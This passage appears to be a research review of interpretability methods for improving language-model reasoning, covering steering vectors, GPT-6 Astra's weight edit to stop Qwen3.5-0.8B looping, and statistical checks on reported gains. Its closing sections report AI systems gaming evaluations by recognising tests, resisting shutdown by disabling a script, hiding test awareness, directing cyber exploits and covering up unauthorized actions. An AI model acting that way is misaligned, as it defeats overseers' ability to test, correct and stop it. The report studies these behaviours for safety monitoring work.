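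Designers still use recall tests. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared candidates for its Kimi Linear architecture on multi-query recall, reversing a sequence and tracking stacks. But it chose the proportion of attention layers by comparing the losses of trained language models, and it kept full attention in one layer out of four. A recall test takes minutes and can rule out a bad layer, but passing it is weak evidence that a large model will be good.

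The same arrangement appears in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, its 24 layers repeat a pattern of three linear-attention layers and one full-attention layer. GPT-6 Astra later edited this model.

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights come from a softmax, so they sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. This is why so much attention goes to the first token, which becomes an attention sink. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that this matters in practice when they tried to save memory by keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens. As soon as the first tokens dropped out, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave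 5.60, so the heads needed tokens at the start to absorb attention but hardly used their content.

Interpretability deserves most of the credit for this method, because the finding led directly to it. The method improves stability. A model that keeps 1,024 tokens in its window can now write indefinitely, but it can't use anything that has left the window, so it doesn't reason any better about long documents.

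Later designs gave heads another way to attend to nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from August 2025, have a learned number b for each head in the denominator of the softmax:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_k))

where s_j is the head's score for token j. With two tokens that both score 0, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. With b = 3, each gets about 0.045, and the head contributes almost nothing. OpenAI's description cites the work on sinks, but doesn't compare the models with versions that lack the extra term, so its effect on their scores is unknown.

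Alibaba's Qwen team described a better-tested change in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They multiplied each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. This improved perplexity, raised MMLU by about 2 points, and cut the share of attention on the first token from about 47% to 5%. The team tried about 30 variants and picked the gate because it trained well. The analysis of attention sinks helped to explain the improvement afterwards, so it deserves less credit here than in the streaming method. Potts would count such informal analysis as interpretability too, but that definition is broad enough to include most good engineering of neural networks.

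### GPT-6 Astra edits a small Qwen model

On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT's computer science laboratory published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which uses internals more directly. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B and asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradients or training loops. A known fault of Qwen3.5-0.8B is that in "thinking" mode it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. The researchers mentioned looping in the prompt as a possible problem but didn't say how to fix it.

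Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the procedure from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It then computed a steering vector in the usual way, as the difference between Qwen's average activations on the two kinds of text at one layer, and scaled it to length 1 to get the loop direction u.

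Astra then changed the matrix W with which an MLP writes to the residual stream. Each column w_j is the vector that one neuron adds when it is active, and uᵀw_j measures how far that vector points towards looping. The edit replaces the column with

w_j − α (uᵀw_j) u

At α = 1 the neuron no longer writes anything along u. Astra applied this edit to every column in layers 15 and 19, and accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 33%. With α = 3 accuracy reached 48%, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used α = 6 on the 64 columns in each layer that wrote most strongly along u in looping text, and scored 55%. Each column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

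Takehi and colleagues tried three search budgets. The table gives the results as percentages, with each answer limited to 32,768 tokens. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the last column is the share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit.

| Forward passes allowed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
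| 10 | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| 50 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

Each of the "50 forward passes" was a request to run Qwen on a whole batch of examples. Fifty would be very few in the usual sense of the term, which is one run of some text through the network. A model needs one such run for every token it writes, so a single long answer could take more than 30,000. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that one request could contain hundreds of examples. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, puts the average batch at 64, which would make about 3,200 examples across the 50 passes.

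Astra also used 158 conversational turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting during an outage. According to Barry, it found the direction in 15 minutes and spent about 8 hours and 28 passes choosing the columns and the strength. It settled on the edit after about 10 hours and used the last 17 passes to retest it.

The post opens with the claim that Astra can tell what a network does "just by looking at the raw weights", and some readers took this to cover the Qwen result. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked from printed weights alone only on networks with fewer than 200,000 weights. With Qwen, it had Python and feedback from thousands of answers. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, adds that a competent human researcher would have tried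 much the same thing. Both points seem right, but the edit still came from interpretability, since Astra chose it by comparing activations. Automating that work still matters, and Franzen reports that the campaign group Pause AI objects that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress.

### Why the edit amounts to steering

A change to the weights looks very different from adding a vector to the activations, but here the two are the same thing. Write h_j for the activity of neuron j at the current token. The MLP adds Σ h_j w_j to the residual stream. After the edit it adds

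Σ h_j w_j − α (Σ_S h_j uᵀw_j) u

where S is the set of edited columns. The first term is what the MLP wrote before. The second is a multiple of the fixed direction u, so the edit adds a steering vector. The expression in brackets sets its strength, and it depends on how active the edited neurons are at that token.

For example, if an edited neuron has uᵀw = 0.5 and its activity is 0.2 in a productive passage, it wrote 0.1 along u before the edit. With α = 6, the edit subtracts 0.6, leaving −0.5. If its activity rises to 1 in a loop, it wrote 0.5 before the edit, and the edit subtracts 3, leaving −2.5. The push away from looping is five times as strong in the loop, in proportion to the neuron's activity.

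The contrast is much weaker in the real model. Syed measured how much the 64 neurons in each layer originally wrote along u. They wrote 56% more in looping answers than in finished ones at layer 15, and 42% more at layer 19. The edit therefore also pushes productive text away from u, but less strongly.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, showed in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's edit is a special case of context-dependent steering, in which the direction is fixed and the strength depends linearly on the current activations. They then kept Astra's direction and trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength. This made the edit more effective but required training, which the original experiment did not.

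They also found that short invented texts gave a much better direction than Qwen's own answers. One likely reason is that real loops come late in an answer and more often on hard problems, while the two texts in each of Astra's pairs differed in little except the repetition.

Barry kept u and automated the other half of the search. His linear program looks for the smallest set of column changes that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a given amount while barely moving productive tokens. It runs in a couple of minutes. With Astra's direction, the resulting edit changed 16,291 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction from Qwen's own answers, the edit scored 47.8%, a smaller loss than the San Diego result would suggest.

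### How repeatable the search is

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises the MIT team for releasing complete logs but notes that it ran each budget only once. Results were also uneven across budgets, with IFEval lower after 25 passes than after 10. It is therefore unclear whether 50 passes are enough or whether Astra was lucky.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the search in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. Astra made three independent attempts on the same model, with 50 requests each, and raised its MATH-500 score by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. The best attempt changed 1,023 weights in a single column, and the worst changed more than a million. In six of 16 searches across seven kinds of task, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement. Large gains are therefore repeatable, but a single search can easily miss them.

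Hu and colleagues also tried Qwen3.5-9B, which starts at 97.7% on MATH-500. The candidate edit for maths scored 97.4%, and Astra discarded it. On SciBench, a test of university-level science problems, the model improved from 72.5% to 75.5%. This gain is more interesting than the big jumps on the smaller model because the starting score is respectable, although it comes from one search.

Takehi and colleagues had included their own control, Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This fits the idea that editing helps only when there is a fault to repair, but the evidence is weak because a model that small may have very little mathematical ability for any method to bring out.

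### Simpler ways to stop the loops

The original post didn't compare the edit with simpler fixes, the simplest of which is to switch thinking off, Qwen's default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a rerun with thinking off, in which the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7% on MATH-500, depending on how one counts answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers hit the limit. The MIT team replied that they had chosen a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that switching thinking off doesn't fix the weights. Both points are true, but the reported gain from 7.9% to 48.1% doesn't show that the unedited model could already do about as well with thinking off.

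Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, is another simple option. Kundu came across it when repeating the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. Claude multiplied the scale of the last normalisation step by 0.6 or 0.68 and did not edit any loop direction. This multiplies every token's score by the same factor. Because the softmax divides scores by the temperature T, a factor of s has the same effect as changing the temperature to T/s, so the temperature of 0.6 effectively became 1.0 or 0.88. The change also strengthened a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. Claude then made "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the thinking more likely. The rescaling alone accounted for about a third of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval.

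Syed supplied the missing comparison with ordinary training. He found the weights with the largest gradients on the model's own correct answers and trained only those, which took minutes. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0%. Training 1,398 weights gave 42.9%, while training the same number in random positions gave 16.3%. Much of the change was in neurons whose activity is nearly constant, so editing one of their columns adds almost the same vector at every token. Syed checked this by training only four such columns, then adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model in their place. On 96 problems, the vectors scored 45.8% and the trained columns 42.7%. The edit therefore doesn't need to vary in strength with the context to break the loops.

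The table collects scores with the 32,768-token limit. Sampling settings differ for the run without thinking, so small differences mean little.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 (%) | Hit the limit (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 6.7 | 93.3 | Kundu |
| Unedited, thinking off | 44.0 | 0.3 | rerun cited by Novaknown |
| Output rescaled by 0.6 | 22.1 | 76.9 | Kundu |
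| Claude's edit, 50 passes | 58.1 | 32.7 | Kundu |
| Astra's edit | 52.1 | 32.0 | Syed |
| 1,398 weights chosen by gradient | 45.7 | 11.5 | Syed |
| Astra's edit plus half of a larger gradient edit | 62.2 | 8.2 | Syed |

Claude's edit did at least as well as Astra's, though it wasn't based on any explanation of what causes the loops. Claude had summaries of Qwen's activations, which Astra may not have had, but its edit mostly just discourages one word. Astra's score is therefore weak evidence that it found *the* cause of looping. Astra's comparison with a random direction is better evidence that u is involved in looping.

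### Did the edit add ability?

Almost all the evidence suggests that the gains came from reducing the loops that kept the model from finishing its answers. In Kundu's test of the unedited model, every MATH-500 answer that finished was correct, so the score was low because the model rarely finished. In the MIT results, the score jumped only when the share of answers hitting the limit fell. When an independent tester ran Astra's edit with thinking off, where there was little looping to fix, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the unedited one on MATH-500, with smaller losses on GSM8K and IFEval. Takehi and colleagues themselves write that fixing loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out.

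Syed suggests that Astra's edit may also improve the reasoning itself. When the model with Astra's edit finishes thinking, its answer is right 76.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the gradient edit. But it finishes only 68% of its answers, compared with 88% for the gradient version, and those are probably the easier ones. The combined edit gives stronger evidence, because its score of 62.2% is well above any reported for the model with thinking off. Syed compared three strengths on the test itself, and 62.2% is the best result, though the other weakened version still scored 59.8%. The most likely explanation is that the long reasoning Qwen had already learned solves some problems that short answers don't, once the model can both keep going and stop.

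The gain also requires long answers. Astra's version averages about 22,000 tokens per answer. When answers are limited to 4,096 tokens, it scores 6.7%, while the version with 1,398 trained weights scores 39.5%.

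## Independent tests: how large and how reliable are the gains?

The people who invented these methods also measured most of the gains described so far. They chose the models, the tests and the competing methods, and few of them ran the experiment more than once. In autumn 2026, several groups published broader comparisons in which the improvements in reasoning look smaller.

### The same methods on the same 280 problems

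In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the standard ways of computing a steering vector on three models. They divided MATH-500 into 160 problems for computing the vectors, 60 for choosing the layer and strength, and 280 for a single final test. They then applied the same vectors and settings to 40 problems from the AMC 2023 contest and 30 from AIME 2024.

For each of the 160 problems, D₊ contained a correct solution by GPT-5.1 and D₋ contained the tested model's own solution, whether right or wrong. Qwen3-8B solves about 81% of such problems, so roughly 130 of its 160 solutions in D₋ were probably correct too. The resulting direction may therefore reflect GPT-5.1's style as much as good reasoning.

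The methods differ in how they use the contrast. One takes the difference between the means. Two take a principal component, one of all the activations and the other of the paired differences. A fourth trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of solution and uses its weights as the vector, and a fifth shifts the output of selected attention heads. The team also amplified a sparse autoencoder feature on Gemma. The table shows the published percentages converted to numbers of correct answers on MATH-500 (out of 280), AMC (out of 40) and AIME (out of 30).

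| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 228 / 24 / 3 | 136 / 10 / 2 | 141 / 5 / 0 |
| Prompting | 222 / 23 / 6 | 146 / 9 / 2 | 134 / 3 / 0 |
| Difference of means | 235 / 24 / 3 | 129 / 12 / 3 | 141 / 5 / 0 |
| Component of activations | 235 / 24 / 7 | 137 / 11 / 3 | 143 / 5 / 0 |
| Component of differences | 232 / 24 / 8 | 139 / 14 / 1 | 139 / 6 / 0 |
| Linear classifier | 236 / 24 / 5 | 145 / 11 / 1 | 143 / 5 / 0 |
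| Attention heads | 233 / 23 / 7 | 133 / 12 / 1 | 142 / 6 / 0 |
| Autoencoder feature | – | – | 139 / 5 / 0 |

On MATH-500, the best internal method raised Qwen's score from 81.43% to 84.29%, a gain of 2.86 percentage points, or eight problems. Llama gained 3.22 points (nine problems) and Gemma gained 0.71 (two problems). But picking the best of five or six methods after the test overstates the benefit of steering. The average gain across all the internal methods was about six problems on Qwen and less than one on each of the other models.

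The gains also transferred poorly. No method improved Qwen's AMC score, although four of the five improved its AIME score. On Llama, the two vectors that did best on MATH-500 also raised the AMC score but reduced the number of correct AIME answers from two to one. Gemma solved no AIME problems with or without steering.

The best vector beat prompting by 14 problems on Qwen and 9 on Gemma, and lost to it by one on Llama. Steering compared better with prompting here than on the benchmark's instruction-following tasks, where prompting succeeded at least 90% of the time and the best vectors 28% to 39%. Perhaps telling a model to reason well adds little because its default behavior is already aimed at that. But the vectors' settings were chosen using 60 problems, and a fairer comparison would use the same 60 to choose among prompts.

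### Which gains exceed the sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's problems as a random sample from all the problems that it could have contained. If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of unsteered Qwen's score is √(0.814 × 0.186 / 280), or 2.3 points, and that of the best steered version's score is 2.2 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.3² + 2.2²) = 3.2 points, which is larger than the 2.9-point gain. For Llama and Gemma it is 4.2 points, also larger than the gains.

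The scores aren't independent, because both versions answered the same problems and tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison:

SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B

where r is the correlation between the two versions' results on individual problems. With r = 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.0 for the other two. The gains on Qwen and Llama then slightly exceed one standard error, but researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance.

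The published totals show a net gain of eight problems, but not how many problems steering fixed and how many it broke. If it fixed ten and broke two, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it fixed 20 and broke 12, the figure would be about 22%. A real effect on Qwen is therefore possible but unproven.

Qwen's AIME score rose from 10.00% to 26.67%, or from three correct answers to eight. If we treat the two runs as independent, the gain is about 1.7 standard errors. Even if steering fixed five problems and broke none, all five changes would go the same way by chance one time in 16. This result is also the best of five methods on one of three models. None of the improvements in the table is clearly larger than luck and selection could explain.

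The next table shows how large a real gain must be for a test to detect it four times out of five, assuming scores near 50%, one answer per problem and r = 0.5. The standard error is then √(0.25/n), and the smallest detectable gain is about 2.8 times that.

| Test | Problems | Smallest detectable gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One AIME contest | 30 | 26 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 22 |
| RealControlBench's part of MATH-500 | 280 | 8.4 |
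| MATH-500 | 500 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.9 |
| Full MATH test | 5,000 | 2.0 |

The first two rows are rough and probably optimistic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these formulas usually make error bars much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred problems. Many of the gains in earlier sections are between 1 and 5 points, which is too small for the individual tests behind them to confirm. A method that improves scores across many tests and models can still be convincing, as with the progress vectors of Zhang and colleagues.

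### What happens when someone repeats the test

Averaging over several answers to each problem removes some of the noise. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), averaging over 32 answers per problem reduced the spread between repeated AIME evaluations to about one point. This makes the score on those 30 problems more precise, but the sample is still small, and another year's contest may suit the method less well.

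Single runs are much less stable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, changing only the random seed, and a model's score varied by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. They recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME 2024.

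They then retested published reasoning models, most of them trained with reinforcement learning rather than built from interpretability findings. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over R1-Distill-1.5B. In the retest, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, and R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7%. Another model, LIMR, beat its base model by 10 points on AIME 2024 but scored slightly below it on AIME 2025. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both. A gain on one small, familiar contest is therefore weak evidence that a method works in general.

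When a method involves training, its results also depend on luck in the training run. *Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a model on its own most common answers three times, with different seeds, and tested each version on the same 175 problems. The first version learned 20 problems and lost 11, the second learned 19 and lost 29, and the third learned 18 and lost 24. Retesting the first version would never have revealed this variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), differences between training runs were about twice the sampling error on a 1,000-question test. This is a serious problem for the data-selection experiments. A study with one training run per mixture, like that of Hua and colleagues, can't separate the effect of the data from the luck of the run.

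### What else steering changes

A vector that raises one score may lower others. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, for making a model bring a given concept into its answers. They tested up to 500 concepts on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They also measured 11 possible side effects, covering fluency, relevance, knowledge, easy maths problems, social bias, truthfulness and the handling of harmful requests. They divided each change by the measure's full range and averaged the results, so 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

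On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects. On the larger model, the strongest method learns its vectors and adjusts their strength to the context. It raised the concept score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2 and increased side effects by 0.12. Side effects generally grew with steering strength. The result doesn't depend much on weighting the measures equally. In more than 99% of a million random weightings, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. This fell to about 90% when most of the weight was on a few measures.

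The damage was worse on prompts unlike the text used to build the vectors. The team built vectors from English text and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the larger model, a plain difference-of-means vector increased expression of the concept slightly more in the other languages (by 0.54) than in English (by 0.46), but the loss of relevance rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Prompting increased expression by 1.08 in both settings and reduced relevance by less than 0.1. So testing only whether the intended effect carries over to a new setting can miss a sharp decline in the relevance of the answers.

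At low strengths, some of these concept vectors slightly improved the smaller model's score on MMLU, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. Nobody had built these vectors to improve reasoning, so an improvement that depends on a vector's direction is weak evidence that the direction represents reasoning.

Steering for one goal can also weaken safety behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to change refusal, hallucination and bias, and measured the effects on other behaviours. Social behaviours such as flattery changed the most, along with moral and political judgments. One vector meant to make Llama-3.1-8B hallucinate less also made it more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Applying a vector only to prompts that resemble its intended targets reduced these side effects but did not eliminate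 them.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points on average in these experiments, which suggests that safety steering needn't reduce reasoning ability much. Neither study used a vector built to improve reasoning, so the results don't show whether such a vector would make a model more or less likely to refuse a harmful request. Comparing only maths scores before and after steering would not show this either.

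### Predicting whether a vector will work

A cheap way to recognise bad vectors in advance would save a lot of failed experiments. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, propose measuring how far apart the two sets of activations are, compared with how much they vary:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance of D₊ + total variance of D₋)

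where v is the difference of the means. If the means are 3 units apart and each set has a total variance of 9, the ratio is 9 / 18 = 0.5. Doubling the distance between the means raises it to 2.

They tested this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset and layer, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer increased with steering strength. This increase had a correlation of 0.76 with the signal-to-noise ratio, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation. In artificial data with a known true direction, a high ratio went with a steering vector close to that direction. Vectors probably often fail because the examples don't isolate the intended concept well.

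None of the 38 datasets involves long reasoning, where I expect the ratio to be less informative. The wording of GPT-5.1's solutions might make them easy to tell from Qwen's, which would give a high ratio for a vector that has little to do with correctness. *RealControlBench* reports a similar failure. When Cai and colleagues looked for attention heads that could control how an answer ends, 650 of Qwen's 1,152 heads perfectly separated the examples with the instruction from those without it, but shifting the selected heads never produced the required ending. The ratio is useful for discarding vectors from noisy examples, but the answers still need to be tested even when the ratio is good.

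### The controls that a convincing claim needs

A model's score can rise after an intervention for reasons unrelated to the interpretability finding that motivated it. The table lists the main alternative explanations, with results from earlier sections that show why each comparison matters.

| Comparison | Alternative explanation | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length (or random components or data) | Any push at that point helps | Random vectors made Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid worse than its base model |
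| Prompt chosen on the same practice problems | An instruction works as well | Adding "To" to the prompt gave most of the last-layer vector's gain |
| Different decoding settings | The unsteered model ran in a poor setting | Switching Qwen3.5-0.8B's thinking off did about as well as Astra's edit |
| Fine-tuning with equal compute | Ordinary training works as well | Syed's brief training came close to Astra's edit |
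| Unseen kinds of task | The method fits one test | Zhang and colleagues' maths vectors also helped with science and code |
| Repeated runs | Luck | Astra's gains varied widely between repeat searches |

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) also recommends repeating experiments outside the Qwen family, because even a random training signal can raise Qwen models' scores. Many of the experiments described in this report used Qwen.

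Decoding settings may account for more of the reported gains than any other item in the table. Zhuang and colleagues' steering brought R1-Distill-1.5B to 78.4% on MATH-500 with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for the same model without steering, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. DeepScaleR scored 81.2% with steering and 87.8% without it at the longer limit. The vector is still useful for getting short answers that take less compute, but it didn't raise either model's score above what the model already reached without steering at the longer limit.

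*RealControlBench* may have a similar weakness. Its unsteered Qwen3-8B solved 10% of the AIME problems, while Chen and colleagues measured 65.3% for the same model on three maths contests. Cai and colleagues probably switched off Qwen's thinking mode, as they did in another part of the benchmark where the model's MATH-500 score was almost the same. If so, the model could solve far more AIME problems by thinking for longer than the eight it solved with the best vector. The benchmark includes prompting and unseen contests, but it doesn't list a random vector or fine-tuning among its comparisons.

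### From small open models to frontier systems

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't add vectors to the strongest closed models, so they have to extrapolate from results on open models.

Gains that come from repairing a fault are the most likely to disappear in frontier models. Many of the largest improvements in this report came from reducing looping, unfinished answers and formatting errors, which should be less common in a well-trained frontier model. The weight edits fit this pattern, since they improved maths in Qwen3.5-0.8B but not in the 9-billion-parameter version. However, the larger model had only about a dozen MATH-500 problems left to get right, so the test couldn't have detected a moderate gain.

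Other gains do not appear to shrink as models get larger. Zhang and colleagues' progress vectors added 4.0 points to the average maths score of both the smallest and the largest Qwen3 model they tested. Siu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the methods with the best balance between intended and unintended effects were largely the same at each size. Both comparisons stayed within one model family, and the largest models were only about eight and five times the size of the smallest. The same kind of steering could have opposite effects in different families. Steering to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A result from Qwen is therefore a poor guide to how a similar vector would affect GPT or Claude.

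Models may also have seen the answers to older tests. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory. This contamination can create a false gain if an intervention raises the score by improving recall, or hide a real gain if the intervention helps only on problems the model has not memorised.

Small models are still useful for showing that an effect is possible and working out why it happens. The experiments establish that adding a fixed direction can change how often a model reaches the right answer, and nothing suggests that this stops at some model size. But they don't give a usable estimate of how much a frontier model would gain. I would guess that the gain from a simple steering vector would be small, because the companies' own training has already removed most of the easy faults. A single well-controlled experiment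 on a large current model, using new problems that it solves about half the time, would be better evidence than any extrapolation from MATH-500.

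## What AI companies say and do about it

The companies that train frontier models can read the models' activations, steer the models and retrain them, so they could easily run the experiments that outside researchers can't. The public record of what they do is mostly statements by their interpretability teams. The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe their work as safety research. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, wants to change how developers train models. Its stated mission is to build AI that is safe and powerful.

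### Google DeepMind's turn to measurable tasks

On 1 December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level) and use whatever method works, including plain prompting. They call this approach "pragmatic interpretability".

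Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. The team learned more from predictions it could test. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary classifiers, but they mostly didn't. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a given person or place. The team lowered their priority but didn't call them useless.

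Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features did no better than this simple vector. Nanda and colleagues note that the vector might also carry some concept related to misalignment, so that subtracting it *caused* the bad behaviour, but they doubt that this happened. The intervention used the same kind of arithmetic as the maths experiments, but its purpose was to measure the model, and the released model didn't need the vector.

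The team now ties each project to a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that shows whether the research is getting closer to its real goal. Nanda and colleagues suggest choosing one by asking whether success on it would convince you that you had made progress on the goal. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

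A higher MATH-500 score would usually fail this test as a proxy for safety, since a vector that shortens answers can raise the score without showing whether the model is honest. But the rule restricts a project's purpose, not its side effects. A better method for finding concept directions could pass the test on a safety task and also make it easier to steer models towards correct solutions.

The post doesn't discuss whether the research might speed up capabilities. Its appendix answers eight other objections, including whether the team is trying to prove itself useful to Google. One commenter came close to raising the issue, arguing that curiosity about how intelligence works was a main driver of AI progress for most of the field's history. Safety researchers who follow their own curiosity without enough thought about strategy, the commenter concluded, may therefore do more harm than good.

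The team's advice to try simple methods first also applies to claims about performance. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with such an instruction.) A team that works this way would compare a maths vector with a good prompt before crediting the vector with an improvement.

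### Anthropic's move to monitoring and causes

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of this work involves monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

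Developers can catch many problems by reading a model's chain of thought, but this works less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that tools for reading activations directly have become more urgent. Work on the causes of model behavior responds to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

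Anthropic's published work fits these priorities. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate rebuilding. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods.

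Simpler tools may work for some of the same tasks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used single neurons in open models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

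Lindsey does not list better performance in maths or code among the priorities. However, tools for finding the causes of bad behaviour can also improve that performance, as in Kou and colleagues' search for useful training data and Astra's repair of the looping Qwen model. The priorities update is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's interpretability team wants to achieve, but much weaker evidence of what other teams at the company might do with its methods.

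### Goodfire's plan to choose what a model learns

Goodfire is far more explicit about using interpretability to build models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, reports that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion and added a line of research called "intentional design". Thomas McGrath's essay for Goodfire, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, explains the idea. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and try again. McGrath wants them to see beforehand what the model would learn from each example, and to decide which of those lessons it should learn.

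The essay's illustration is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the features of a sparse autoencoder and gives each one the score

(1/T) · Σ a_t (d · g_t)

where T is the number of tokens, a_t is the feature's activation at token t, d is its direction, and g_t is the gradient of the training error with respect to the residual stream at that token. A negative score means that strengthening the feature would reduce the error, so training will tend to strengthen it.

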